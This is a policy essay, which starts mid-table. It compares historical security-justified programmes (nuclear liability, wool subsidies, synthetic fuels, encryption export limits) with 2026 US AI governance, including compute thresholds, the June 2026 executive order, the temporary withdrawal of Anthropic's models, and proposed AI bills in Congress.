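| Limits on liability for nuclear accidents | 1957 | 1967 | Still in force, and open to new reactors until the end of 2065 |
| Payments to wool producers | 1955 | 1959 | Ended after 1995 |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | 1980 | 1997 at the latest | Abolished in 1986 |
| Export limits on strong encryption | During the Cold War | None | Mostly lifted in 2000 |

### Nuclear accident liability

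American officials once spoke of civilian nuclear power much as they now speak of AI. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) quotes a member of the Atomic Energy Commission who warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. He feared that countries short of energy would move towards Moscow if the Soviets won. Although energy forecasts showed no immediate need for reactors, Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, mainly to keep America's lead in the technology and the prestige that went with it.

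Utilities were reluctant to build reactors, partly because a serious accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability at $560 million per accident, of which private insurance covered $60 million and the government promised the other $500 million. The Act's stated purposes were to guarantee compensation for victims and to encourage a private industry. The security argument therefore supported the Act only indirectly, by explaining why the country wanted reactors quickly.

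The act originally authorised this protection for only ten years, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*. Congress has since extended it five times, and the extensions have become longer: ten years in 1965 and in 1975, fifteen in 1988, about twenty in 2005 and forty in 2024. Unless Congress repeals it, a temporary measure to help a new industry will therefore be available to new reactors for at least 108 years.

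Investment made under the act became an argument for keeping it. In 1974 Congress passed an extension with a clause that would have let it cancel the extension later without the president's signature. According to a White House file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the Atomic Energy Commission thought that the clause raised a constitutional problem but that a veto would "severely impede utility decisions to invest in nuclear power plants". President Ford vetoed the bill anyway, and the following year Congress passed an extension without the constitutional problem.

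Insurance outside the nuclear industry also adapted to the act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), all American property and liability insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents because the act covers them. If Congress repealed the act without replacing it, a homeowner near a reactor could lose guaranteed compensation and have no ordinary insurance for an accident. So even people who never wanted nuclear power would have a reason to keep the law that helped create it.

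The Price-Anderson Act's end dates had less force than they appeared to, because they applied to the power to cover new plants and did not end cover already promised. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under The Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a history written for a group of energy contractors, explains that a plant with a construction permit keeps its cover for the life of its licence. Authority to cover new plants lapsed from August 1987 to August 1988, and again for two periods between 2002 and 2005, but existing plants kept their protection throughout.

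But one part of the government's support did recede. In 1975 Congress made reactor owners share any accident costs above a plant's own insurance, then at $5 million per reactor. When the 80th large reactor was licensed in November 1982, those shares totalled $400 million, which together with $160 million of private insurance matched the original limit of $560 million. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), explains that large reactors then no longer needed the federal promise to pay.

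The limit itself remained but is now much higher, at about $16.3 billion for an accident at one reactor. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit would be $47.8 billion for an accident at three reactors on one site, as at Fukushima in 2011. It cites media reports that damages to the public at Fukushima exceeded $90 billion. The same damages in the United States would leave more than $42 billion for Congress to deal with or for victims to bear. No American accident has come near the limit. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments.

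Whether this is lock-in depends on how much weight the repeated votes deserve. Several committees held long hearings before the 1988 and 2005 extensions, and Congress changed the terms substantially, which suggests that it chose to keep the policy. But by then the country already had dozens of reactors and an insurance market built around the act. Legislators might not have adopted a liability limit in 2024 if none had existed. The Cold War race does not explain their vote that year, since it had ended more than thirty years earlier.

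### Wool for uniforms

American troops wore wool in the Second World War and in Korea, and much of it came from abroad. In the National Wool Act of 1954, Congress called wool an "essential and strategic commodity" and set a target of 300 million pounds of home-grown shorn wool a year "as a measure of national security". The first payments covered wool sold in the four years up to March 1959.

The government paid each producer a percentage of what their wool sold for. If the average market price was 50 cents a pound and the official target was 62 cents, every producer received an extra 24 percent, so those with better wool or more sheep got more. Congress tied the total to revenue from import duties on wool, which made the programme look as though foreign suppliers paid for it.

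The security reason for the wool payments did not last long. The Defense Department removed wool from its list of strategic materials in 1960 as synthetic fibres improved, but Congress kept renewing the payments for another three decades. Shorn wool production never reached the programme's own target, and by 1990 it was less than a third of it. That year the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a report subtitled *Need for Program Still in Question*.

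Producers had strong reasons to defend the payments, while each taxpayer paid less than a dollar a year for them. Few people outside ranching states knew about the payments, so Freitas-Groff's explanation, fading attention, fits as well as lobbying does. The payments became better known in the early 1990s, when journalists and politicians looking for ways to cut the deficit made wool and mohair, the hair of Angora goats, a standard example of waste. In 1993, Congress voted to reduce the payments for two years and then end them.

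Support returned in 2002, when Congress made wool and mohair producers eligible for the loans it offered crop growers, which pay out when prices are low. Congress has since renewed that help. Defence played no real part in the decision, but the earlier programme had left behind producers' organisations that knew how to lobby for support.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had far more money than the wool programme but lasted less than six years. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and the Iranian revolution of 1979, President Jimmy Carter proposed a government corporation to help companies make oil and gas from coal and shale. He compared it to the synthetic rubber programme of the Second World War and promised to "win the energy war".

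Congress created the corporation in June 1980, in a law that also amended the Defense Production Act. The law provided about $20 billion at first, with as much as $88 billion planned in total. The target was the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The corporation could make no new awards after September 1992 and had to close by 1997.

Cheaper oil removed most of the case for the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. Oil cost more than $30 a barrel in 1981 and less than $15 in the spring of 1986, so synthetic fuel would have needed large subsidies for as long as it was produced. Exxon abandoned its Colony shale project in Colorado in May 1982, which put more than 2,000 people out of work. The Reagan administration disliked the corporation, whose directors were accused of mismanagement and conflicts of interest, and both environmental groups and fiscal conservatives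 opposed it. Congress withdrew most of the corporation's money in December 1985 and closed it the following April.

By then the corporation had signed contracts for only a few projects, so few workers, suppliers or towns depended on it. The planned $88 billion gave it very little political protection because most of the money had never been spent. This suggests that the announced cost of AI infrastructure is a poor measure of how hard the policy would be to end.

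Some of the wider synthetic fuels effort did survive. Union Oil kept making shale oil in Colorado under a federal price guarantee until it closed the plant in 1991. The Energy Department had also guaranteed a loan for a North Dakota plant that turns coal into gas. The owners walked away in 1985, leaving the department with about $1.5 billion of debt. The department took over the plant and sold it to a local electricity cooperative in 1988 for a small part of its original cost. Because the public had absorbed most of the debt, the new owner could run the plant cheaply, and it was still making gas decades later.

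### Export limits on encryption

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the right key. During the Cold War, the United States classed it as a weapon under its export rules because US intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. The restrictions had no planned end date.

The 1990s limits on encryption exports, like today's limits on AI chips, used a numerical threshold. Companies could generally export mass-market software easily only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. The limit stayed the same while computers got faster. In 1997 a graduate student used about 250 machines to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

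Software companies lost foreign customers to competitors that faced no such rule, and internet commerce gave banks and retailers a reason to want strong encryption everywhere. Campaigners showed how weak the controls were by printing source code in books, which they could legally send abroad for others to scan. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that licensing encryption source code violated freedom of speech, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a technical review.

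The encryption controls had created their own opponents, as Pierson's idea of self-undermining feedback would suggest. The security agencies still wanted to read foreign messages, but that reason no longer prevailed because the controls had become expensive for a growing industry and were not keeping strong encryption out of foreign hands.

The encryption case gives only limited support to the view that chip controls will also be relaxed. Nvidia has lobbied against the controls much as software companies lobbied against encryption limits. But an advanced chip can't be published in a book, as encryption code was, and the few companies that can make one are in the United States or allied countries. Chip controls should therefore remain enforceable for longer, at least until China can make enough good chips of its own.

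After the government dropped its limit on encryption strength, some export rules remained, including reviews and reports for certain products and tighter limits on sales to foreign governments. The old limit also led to a lasting technical flaw. Programmers had built weak "export-grade" encryption into web software to comply with it, and many servers still accepted that encryption in 2015, fifteen years after the limit ended. Researchers showed that year that an attacker could trick some browsers and servers into using it and then read supposedly secure traffic.

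### Do crisis powers ever fully recede?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known argument that governments keep some of the powers they gain in a crisis. He described a ratchet in which government grows at its normal pace until a war or depression, when it takes on new powers quickly. After the crisis it gives up many of them, but not all, and resumes normal growth from a higher level than it would have reached without the crisis.

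Higgs cared more about the government's authority than its spending. Spending can fall sharply after a war while the legal powers remain available. One of his examples is the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Franklin Roosevelt used to close the country's banks in 1933, fifteen years after the war for which Congress had passed it. Higgs also thought each crisis changes what people believe government may properly do, so the next expansion meets less resistance.

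Some part of the policy remained in all four cases, which fits the literal claim that crisis powers never fully recede. But no case could count against the ratchet if every remnant, however small, is evidence for it. A few reporting rules for encryption software are a much lighter restriction than treating it as a weapon, and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation lost its money, its staff and its legal existence.

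Higgs's more careful claim compares government after a crisis with what it would have been without the crisis. Nuclear liability supports this claim fairly well, since it is hard to imagine Congress inventing that arrangement for an ordinary industry. Wool gives partial support, because the payments lasted 35 years after the Pentagon stopped wanting them but then ended by an ordinary vote. Encryption counts against a strong ratchet, because the government gave up most of the restriction while its security agencies still valued it.

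Synthetic fuel policy left a lasting legal authority, even though its funding record looks like the clearest failure of the thesis. The 1980 law also designated energy a "strategic and critical material" under the Defense Production Act. Congress kept the designation when it abolished the corporation, and it was still in the act when Trump used the act for coal, gas and grid equipment in April 2026. Higgs had this kind of leftover in mind. The designation cost nothing for decades and attracted almost no attention, which may be why nobody removed it.

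The four histories also suggest that security often stops being a major reason for keeping a policy long before the policy ends. After the Cold War race ended, Congress kept extending the nuclear liability law for its other original aims, compensating victims and supporting the industry. The wool policy continued as farm support. A future government might likewise keep policies that favour data centres to protect local jobs or tax revenue after the rivalry with China eased, and disproving the original security argument would then do little to end them.

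These examples cannot tell us how often such policies survive. Nuclear liability and wool are familiar largely because those policies lasted so long, while people rarely write histories of programmes that ended quietly after two years. Suppose that only 20 percent of security programmes survive for thirty years, but that writers are five times as likely to discuss the survivors. Survivors would then make up about 56 percent of the programmes discussed.

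Four cases would be too few even without that bias. Three of them (nuclear liability, the wool payments and the strict encryption controls) lasted more than thirty years. If the four had been chosen at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of such policies that last that long would run from about 19 to 99 percent. A better estimate would start with a complete list, such as every product the government declared essential to defence in the 1950s, and follow each one, including those now forgotten.

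## Does the security framing make AI itself harder to regulate later?

A government that treats computing power as a security asset may support data centres for longer than it otherwise would. It may also become less willing to regulate AI models, the trained systems that run in those data centres. These effects are separate. A government could keep offering data centres land and fast permits while requiring strict safety tests before a developer releases a model, or it could end all support for data centres and still not regulate models.

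Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws used the security argument against state rules on AI models but left states free to refuse data centres. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of the order, opens with the claim that American leadership in AI will promote national and economic security. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to list the state AI laws it considered "onerous", according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The federal law planned in the order would not override most state data-centre rules.

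Financial interests still link the data-centre buildout to the regulation of models. Companies that have borrowed to build data centres expect to repay the debt by selling access to models, so a rule that delays a model costs them more as the buildout grows. Trump regards the industry as an engine of the stock market and critical to global competition, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A later president who no longer worried about China might still hesitate to regulate models for fear of causing a market fall.

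### The argument of *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the security framing does weaken the regulation of AI. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, describes a cycle with four steps:

1. Officials equate leadership in AI with national security.
2. They believe that regulation slows their own developers and so endangers that leadership.
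3. Officials in rival countries reason the same way.
4. Each government weakens or postpones its rules, which gives the others a further reason to do so.

Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up its logic as "win first, tidy up later". He shows that many influential people have made this argument. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without European-style regulation. OpenAI told the government that state AI rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose the race.

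These examples are better evidence that people made the security argument than that it affected policy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban. Companies also resist regulation in industries with no foreign rival, so some AI rules would probably have failed even if nobody had mentioned China.

Abiri thinks the policy is a mistake even on its own terms, because it would make sense only if a lead in AI lasted, regulation slowed developers considerably, and being first made a country safer. As evidence that a lead doesn't last, he cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The MMLU result exaggerates the change, since leading models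 were already near the top of the scale and had little room to pull ahead.

Later data support the same conclusion. Lawfare reports that in late 2024, Chinese models with freely downloadable parameters accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. In 2026 they accounted for about 61 percent of usage among the top models there. Low prices explain some of that growth, so it is stronger evidence of how easily customers switch than of how capable the models are.

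If a lead lasts only months, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to get it. But when rivals catch up that quickly, safety rules can also do less. If a developer holds back a dangerous model for a year, a rival abroad may release a similar one after six months. Domestic rules could then give people time to prepare, but they could not stop the capability from becoming available.

Abiri relies mostly on evidence from other industries to judge whether regulation slows developers. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision, and the scheme cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. Firms that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator had chosen which firms to admit, and those that finished were probably stronger to begin with. The median American drug review fell from 26.6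 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees. This suggests that better-staffed regulators are faster, but it doesn't show that review places no burden on developers. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, and his conclusion that a rule's design matters more than its existence seems sound.

### Do rivals reason alike?

The weakest premise in Abiri's argument is that rival governments reason alike. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments and algorithm filings. Baidu waited roughly six months for its ERNIE Bot to pass an assessment. Abiri himself calls the idea of China as an AI "wild west" largely a myth. That supports his case against American deregulators, but it makes the cycle he describes look less mutual.

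Abiri has some evidence from Beijing. Between the draft and final versions of the 2023 rules, officials dropped a general requirement for licences before release, and Reuters judged the result far less onerous. Yet the final version still placed new obligations on Chinese companies. Abiri also concedes that outsiders must infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

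The cycle may therefore be mostly American, driven by a belief about China rather than by what China does. That would make it easier to end, because a government acting on a mistaken belief could change course once it had better information. If two governments were each loosening rules in response to the other, neither could safely stop alone.

### How computing power could help governments regulate AI

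The security argument can also justify controls on AI. Governments restrict explosives and pathogens because they are dangerous, and few people think their importance to defence is a reason to leave them unregulated. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that Trump's June 2026 order frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

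Officials can also control chips more easily than software, which can spread in seconds, as Meta discovered when someone leaked its LLaMA model in 2023. So the buildout could make the industry easier to supervise, even though it also makes governments reluctant to offend the industry.

A compute threshold attaches legal duties to any model whose training used more than a set number of operations. A regulator can estimate the total as

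*C* = *N* × *p* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *p* the most operations one chip can perform per second, *u* the share of that maximum achieved in practice and *t* the time in seconds. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent of the maximum, 100,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order on AI. A cluster of 750, the approximate limit in the November 2026 export rule, would take more than ten years.

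But fixed thresholds go out of date. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, as Egan estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years and no longer be subject to the duty. Gupta and Reddie's objection that compute is a poor measure of danger applies here too. A threshold works better for deciding which models officials should examine than which to forbid.

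Officials learn that a model exists through reporting duties. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required developers above the threshold to report their training plans and safety-test results, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. The duty on owners matters because a developer that hid a training run would still struggle to hide the building where it took place.

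Customer checks extend the idea to rented computing. A cloud provider would verify a customer's identity and owners, as a bank must when someone opens an account, and report any customer whose usage looked like a large training run. Someone could split a training run among several providers, so officials would have to compare the providers' reports.

Chip location verification would show whether an exported chip had stayed where its buyer promised. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a smuggler cannot make it look nearer unless the signal takes a faster route or somebody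 extracts the key.

| Tool | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | California uses 10²⁶ operations and the EU 10²⁵; the federal threshold ended when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 |
| Reporting duties | California and the EU require reports of serious incidents; federal arrangements for models are voluntary |
| Customer checks | The export rules of January and November 2026 require some for exported chips; a broader rule for cloud companies, proposed in January 2024, was unfinished when Biden left office |
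| Chip location verification | Proposed in the Chip Security Act of 2025 |

American law regulates who abroad may use AI chips much more strictly than what American developers do with them at home. The model evaluations that Trump dropped from Biden's infrastructure order would have narrowed that gap.

### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities. The White House responded by drafting an order on testing such models before release. An early draft gave the government 90 days of access. After the technology investor David Sacks and others in the industry lobbied against the draft, the limit became 30 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

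Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence, uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. Trump added that nothing in that part of the order authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

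### How the government made Anthropic withdraw two models

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either version, including foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both off for everyone.

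According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the legal basis for the controls was the department's power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule that lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both uses were new, and the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. Three of its own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, supported the view that remote use of software was not an export, and the House's pending bill on remote access implied the same.

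The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said that this method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that the letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the withdrawal kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government did not publish an assessment to compare them with.

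On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported method, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power.

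OpenAI received no such letter, but at the government's request it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, instead of launching it generally as it had intended. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration gave the company a "green light" for the wider release on 8 July.

### Does this amount to licensing?

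The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so its consent was hardly free. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer with very different politics, takes a similar view and calls the arrangement involuntary preapproval. A White House official disagreed, telling CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), but two other people told CNBC that it was deciding who could have early access.

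The White House has a point in law, because a company that skipped the June framework would break no rule. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block compulsory licensing that had no statute behind it. But the Commerce Department found a statute it could use in export law, and the threat of another letter may be enough to make developers wait. "Licensing" therefore fairly describes the pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in June, though two cases are too few to show how the government treats most new models. Sacks said that officials meant the order for large advances in cyber ability, not routine updates.

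The administration has kept adding informal controls. In September Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external safety audits. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

These events contradict the simplest version of Abiri's argument. An administration that had cited the race with China to remove AI rules used national-security law to take two of the most capable American models off the market. A more careful version still holds, because the security framing seems to affect which rules are possible and who makes them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access from open politics to national security. Export letters can stop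 a model that helps hackers, but they don't help when a model discriminates against job applicants. The administration still opposes many of the state laws that address such harms.

### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace or extend these informal controls. None had become law by 5 December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
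| FRONTIER Act, revised | Set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of models that threaten catastrophe |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator sets safeguards |
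| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill | Halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress enacts AI safeguards |

Hashim and colleagues regard MONITOR and SAFE as the strongest bills so far and note that neither they nor FRONTIER would override stricter state laws. In November, *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026) still described FRONTIER as overriding some of them. Leaving stricter state laws in place is a marked change from May 2025, when the House voted to suspend state AI regulation for ten years, and it suggests that the race argument has lost some of its force in Congress.

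The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt data centre construction until safeguards on AI models are in place. Companies that want to build would have a reason to accept safeguards, and people who object to a local data centre would have a reason to care about AI safety. But existing data centres would keep running, so companies that already have enough computing power could keep training models and might welcome the barrier to newcomers.

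Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to act, and no other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These limits would have made the June withdrawal much harder. The bill would also override some state laws, so Anthropic would gain protection from both federal and state officials in return for accepting audits and reporting duties.

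Any of these bills will be hard to pass. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September but none had reached the floor. Bills still pending when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

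Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) nevertheless finds support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks. The security framing may help, because a Republican who dislikes regulation can more easily vote for tests meant to keep cyber weapons from China than for a general AI law.

### Is control by executive discretion hard to reverse?

In principle, a new president could end the June arrangements almost at once. The order has no statute behind it, the framework is voluntary, and the Commerce Department has already withdrawn an export letter within three weeks. Ending the arrangements would require little compensation, unlike ending a fifty-year lease. Some effects might still last. CyberScoop expected Anthropic's new filter to make Fable 5 harder to use for defensive security work, and the filter remained after the controls ended.

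Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to challenge. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models it covered. If a president used the framework to favour one company or punish another, outsiders might never find out. Freitas-Groff found that repeal depends on attention, and a policy that few people can observe is unlikely to get it.

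De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably test dangerous models before release, but warns that White House discretion could become the permanent way of governing them. She proposes instead that the government publish the threshold that triggers a review and keep the tests secret, as export rules have long done for encryption and computer hardware. The NSA could publish such a threshold without revealing how it measures a model's hacking ability.

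Courts offer a limited check. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the statute normally used to challenge agencies, so opponents have to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued over the June letter, arguing that officials had exceeded their powers. Because the department lifted the controls so soon, a judge may never decide whether it had the power to impose them, and officials could do so again.

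Two rulings in a different dispute suggest how far judges will defer to the government on security. Anthropic had asked the Defense Department for assurances that it would not use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused and declared the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under another law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

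The appeals ruling is evidence of deference, since almost any developer can influence its models, and so the same reasoning could apply to the company's competitors. It also lends some support to Abiri, because the government used a security label against a company that had tried to limit how the military used AI. But the judges were divided, and the California court was willing to examine the government's motives. The designations also concern what the government buys, and judges might be less deferential if officials stopped a company from selling to everyone else.

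Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks Congress should set standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also recommends writing each agency's role into law and having the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead evaluation instead of the NSA. A statute would be harder to repeal than the June order, so here more durable law could reduce arbitrary power.

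Whether the present system is locked in depends on whether we consider the president or Congress. Presidents of either party may keep the system because they like having a say over the most powerful models, which would be persistence rather than lock-in. A majority in Congress that disliked the system could hold hearings and withhold money, but abolishing it by law would require either the signature of the president who benefits from it or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

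## Can governments support the buildout and still keep the power to change course?

A president can revoke an executive order in a day, so few lenders will finance a power plant based on one alone. If the government signs long contracts instead, companies may build, but its successors inherit the contracts. Governments can ease this conflict by agreeing at the start what each side will owe if it withdraws.

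### Why investors want lasting promises

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in early 2025 that uncertainty about permits, technology and future rules makes investors demand higher returns from energy projects. Its example is a gas plant built for a data centre. The owner can take up to about 20 years to recover the cost, and a carbon rule that one president repeals could return under the next, long before then.

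Suppose a power plant costs $1 billion and its investors want 8 percent a year, in equal payments over 20 years. With no political risk, they need about $102 million a year. Now suppose that each year there is a 4 percent chance that a new government cancels the terms and all later payments stop. The investors then need about $138 million a year to expect the same return, and whoever buys the electricity pays the difference. On this view, a policy that is hard to reverse is working as intended, because its durability makes the plant affordable.

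The argument is much stronger for power plants than for chips. IFP puts the working life of AI chips at around four years, so their owners don't need a twenty-year promise. A government can remove only the political part of the risk. If it guarantees a plant's income and demand for AI then falls, taxpayers bear the loss.

### What waiting is worth

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck make the opposing case in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). When a decision is expensive to undo and better information is coming, the option to wait has its own value, which is lost by committing now.

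Suppose a power line costs $1 billion. It will be worth $1.9 billion if the expected data centres arrive and $300 million if they don't. With even odds, building now gains $100 million on average. Waiting a year and building only if the data centres arrive gains $900 million half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $450 million. Delay has costs too, but in this example they would have to exceed $700 million in the case where the data centres arrive for building now to be the better choice.

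Much of the disagreement over AI infrastructure is about how much harm a delay would do. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate only what a delay costs a data centre's owner. People who think a few months' lead over China could be decisive would expect far greater harm to the country as a whole. Those who expect AI to spread gradually would expect much less harm and would rather build in stages.

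The public often commits to a site while the company can still wait. IFP points out that an owner can reconsider the site whenever it replaces its chips, perhaps four or five times during the payback period of a gas plant. A utility that has built a line to the site cannot reconsider. This is a good reason to make the company commit for longer than its chips will last.

Investors need to know how much money they could lose, and a government can give them that information without promising never to change the policy. If it published a scale of compensation, investors could plan for the worst case and a later government would know how much it would have to pay to end the policy.

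### Leases, tax relief and deposits

A break clause lets one side end a lease on set dates, usually with notice and a payment. With one, a future government would not have to choose between waiting out a fifty-year lease and arguing in court over damages. The default terms for military land go further and let the government end the lease at any time. A compromise would let the government end it every ten years if it paid the unrecovered cost of the buildings. Developers would probably accept this risk on land they wanted badly, such as a site with power already available.

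Repayment conditions, or clawbacks, let a government recover public money from a company that breaks its side of a bargain. The AI Now Institute cites the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. If a recipient does prohibited research with certain foreign entities, the Commerce Department can recover up to the full award.

Clawbacks don't help a government that has changed its mind. Ohio's legislators tried to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data-centre materials in the 2026–2027 budget, but Governor Mike DeWine overruled them, according to WVXU's *Ohio House bill would extend data center tariff to rest of state* (2026). A clawback would have been irrelevant because the companies had broken no promise. The clause in Virginia's agreements that lets the legislature move the end date works better in that situation because it gives the state a legal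 way out. Even so, the 2026 dispute showed that using the clause can still be politically difficult.

Deposits protect other customers when a developer asks for power and then cancels. Shaw Local's *Regulators OK ComEd’s plan to increase deposit costs for large-load projects* (2026) describes the rules that Illinois approved in March for the utility ComEd. A project of 50 to 200 megawatts starts with a deposit of $1 million, and each further 100 megawatts adds $500,000. If the developer cancels, ComEd deducts what it has already spent and returns the rest.

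A 1,000-megawatt project would therefore deposit $5 million, or $5,000 per megawatt. From 2027, Virginia will require collateral of up to 300 times as much per megawatt, although it secures a signed contract rather than an application. The Illinois deposit may discourage a developer with no money, but it would do little to deter one applying for the same project in several states. Brad Klein of the Environmental Law and Policy Center also objected that ComEd spreads much of the cost of new infrastructure over all its customers, and the deposit covers only the data centre's share.

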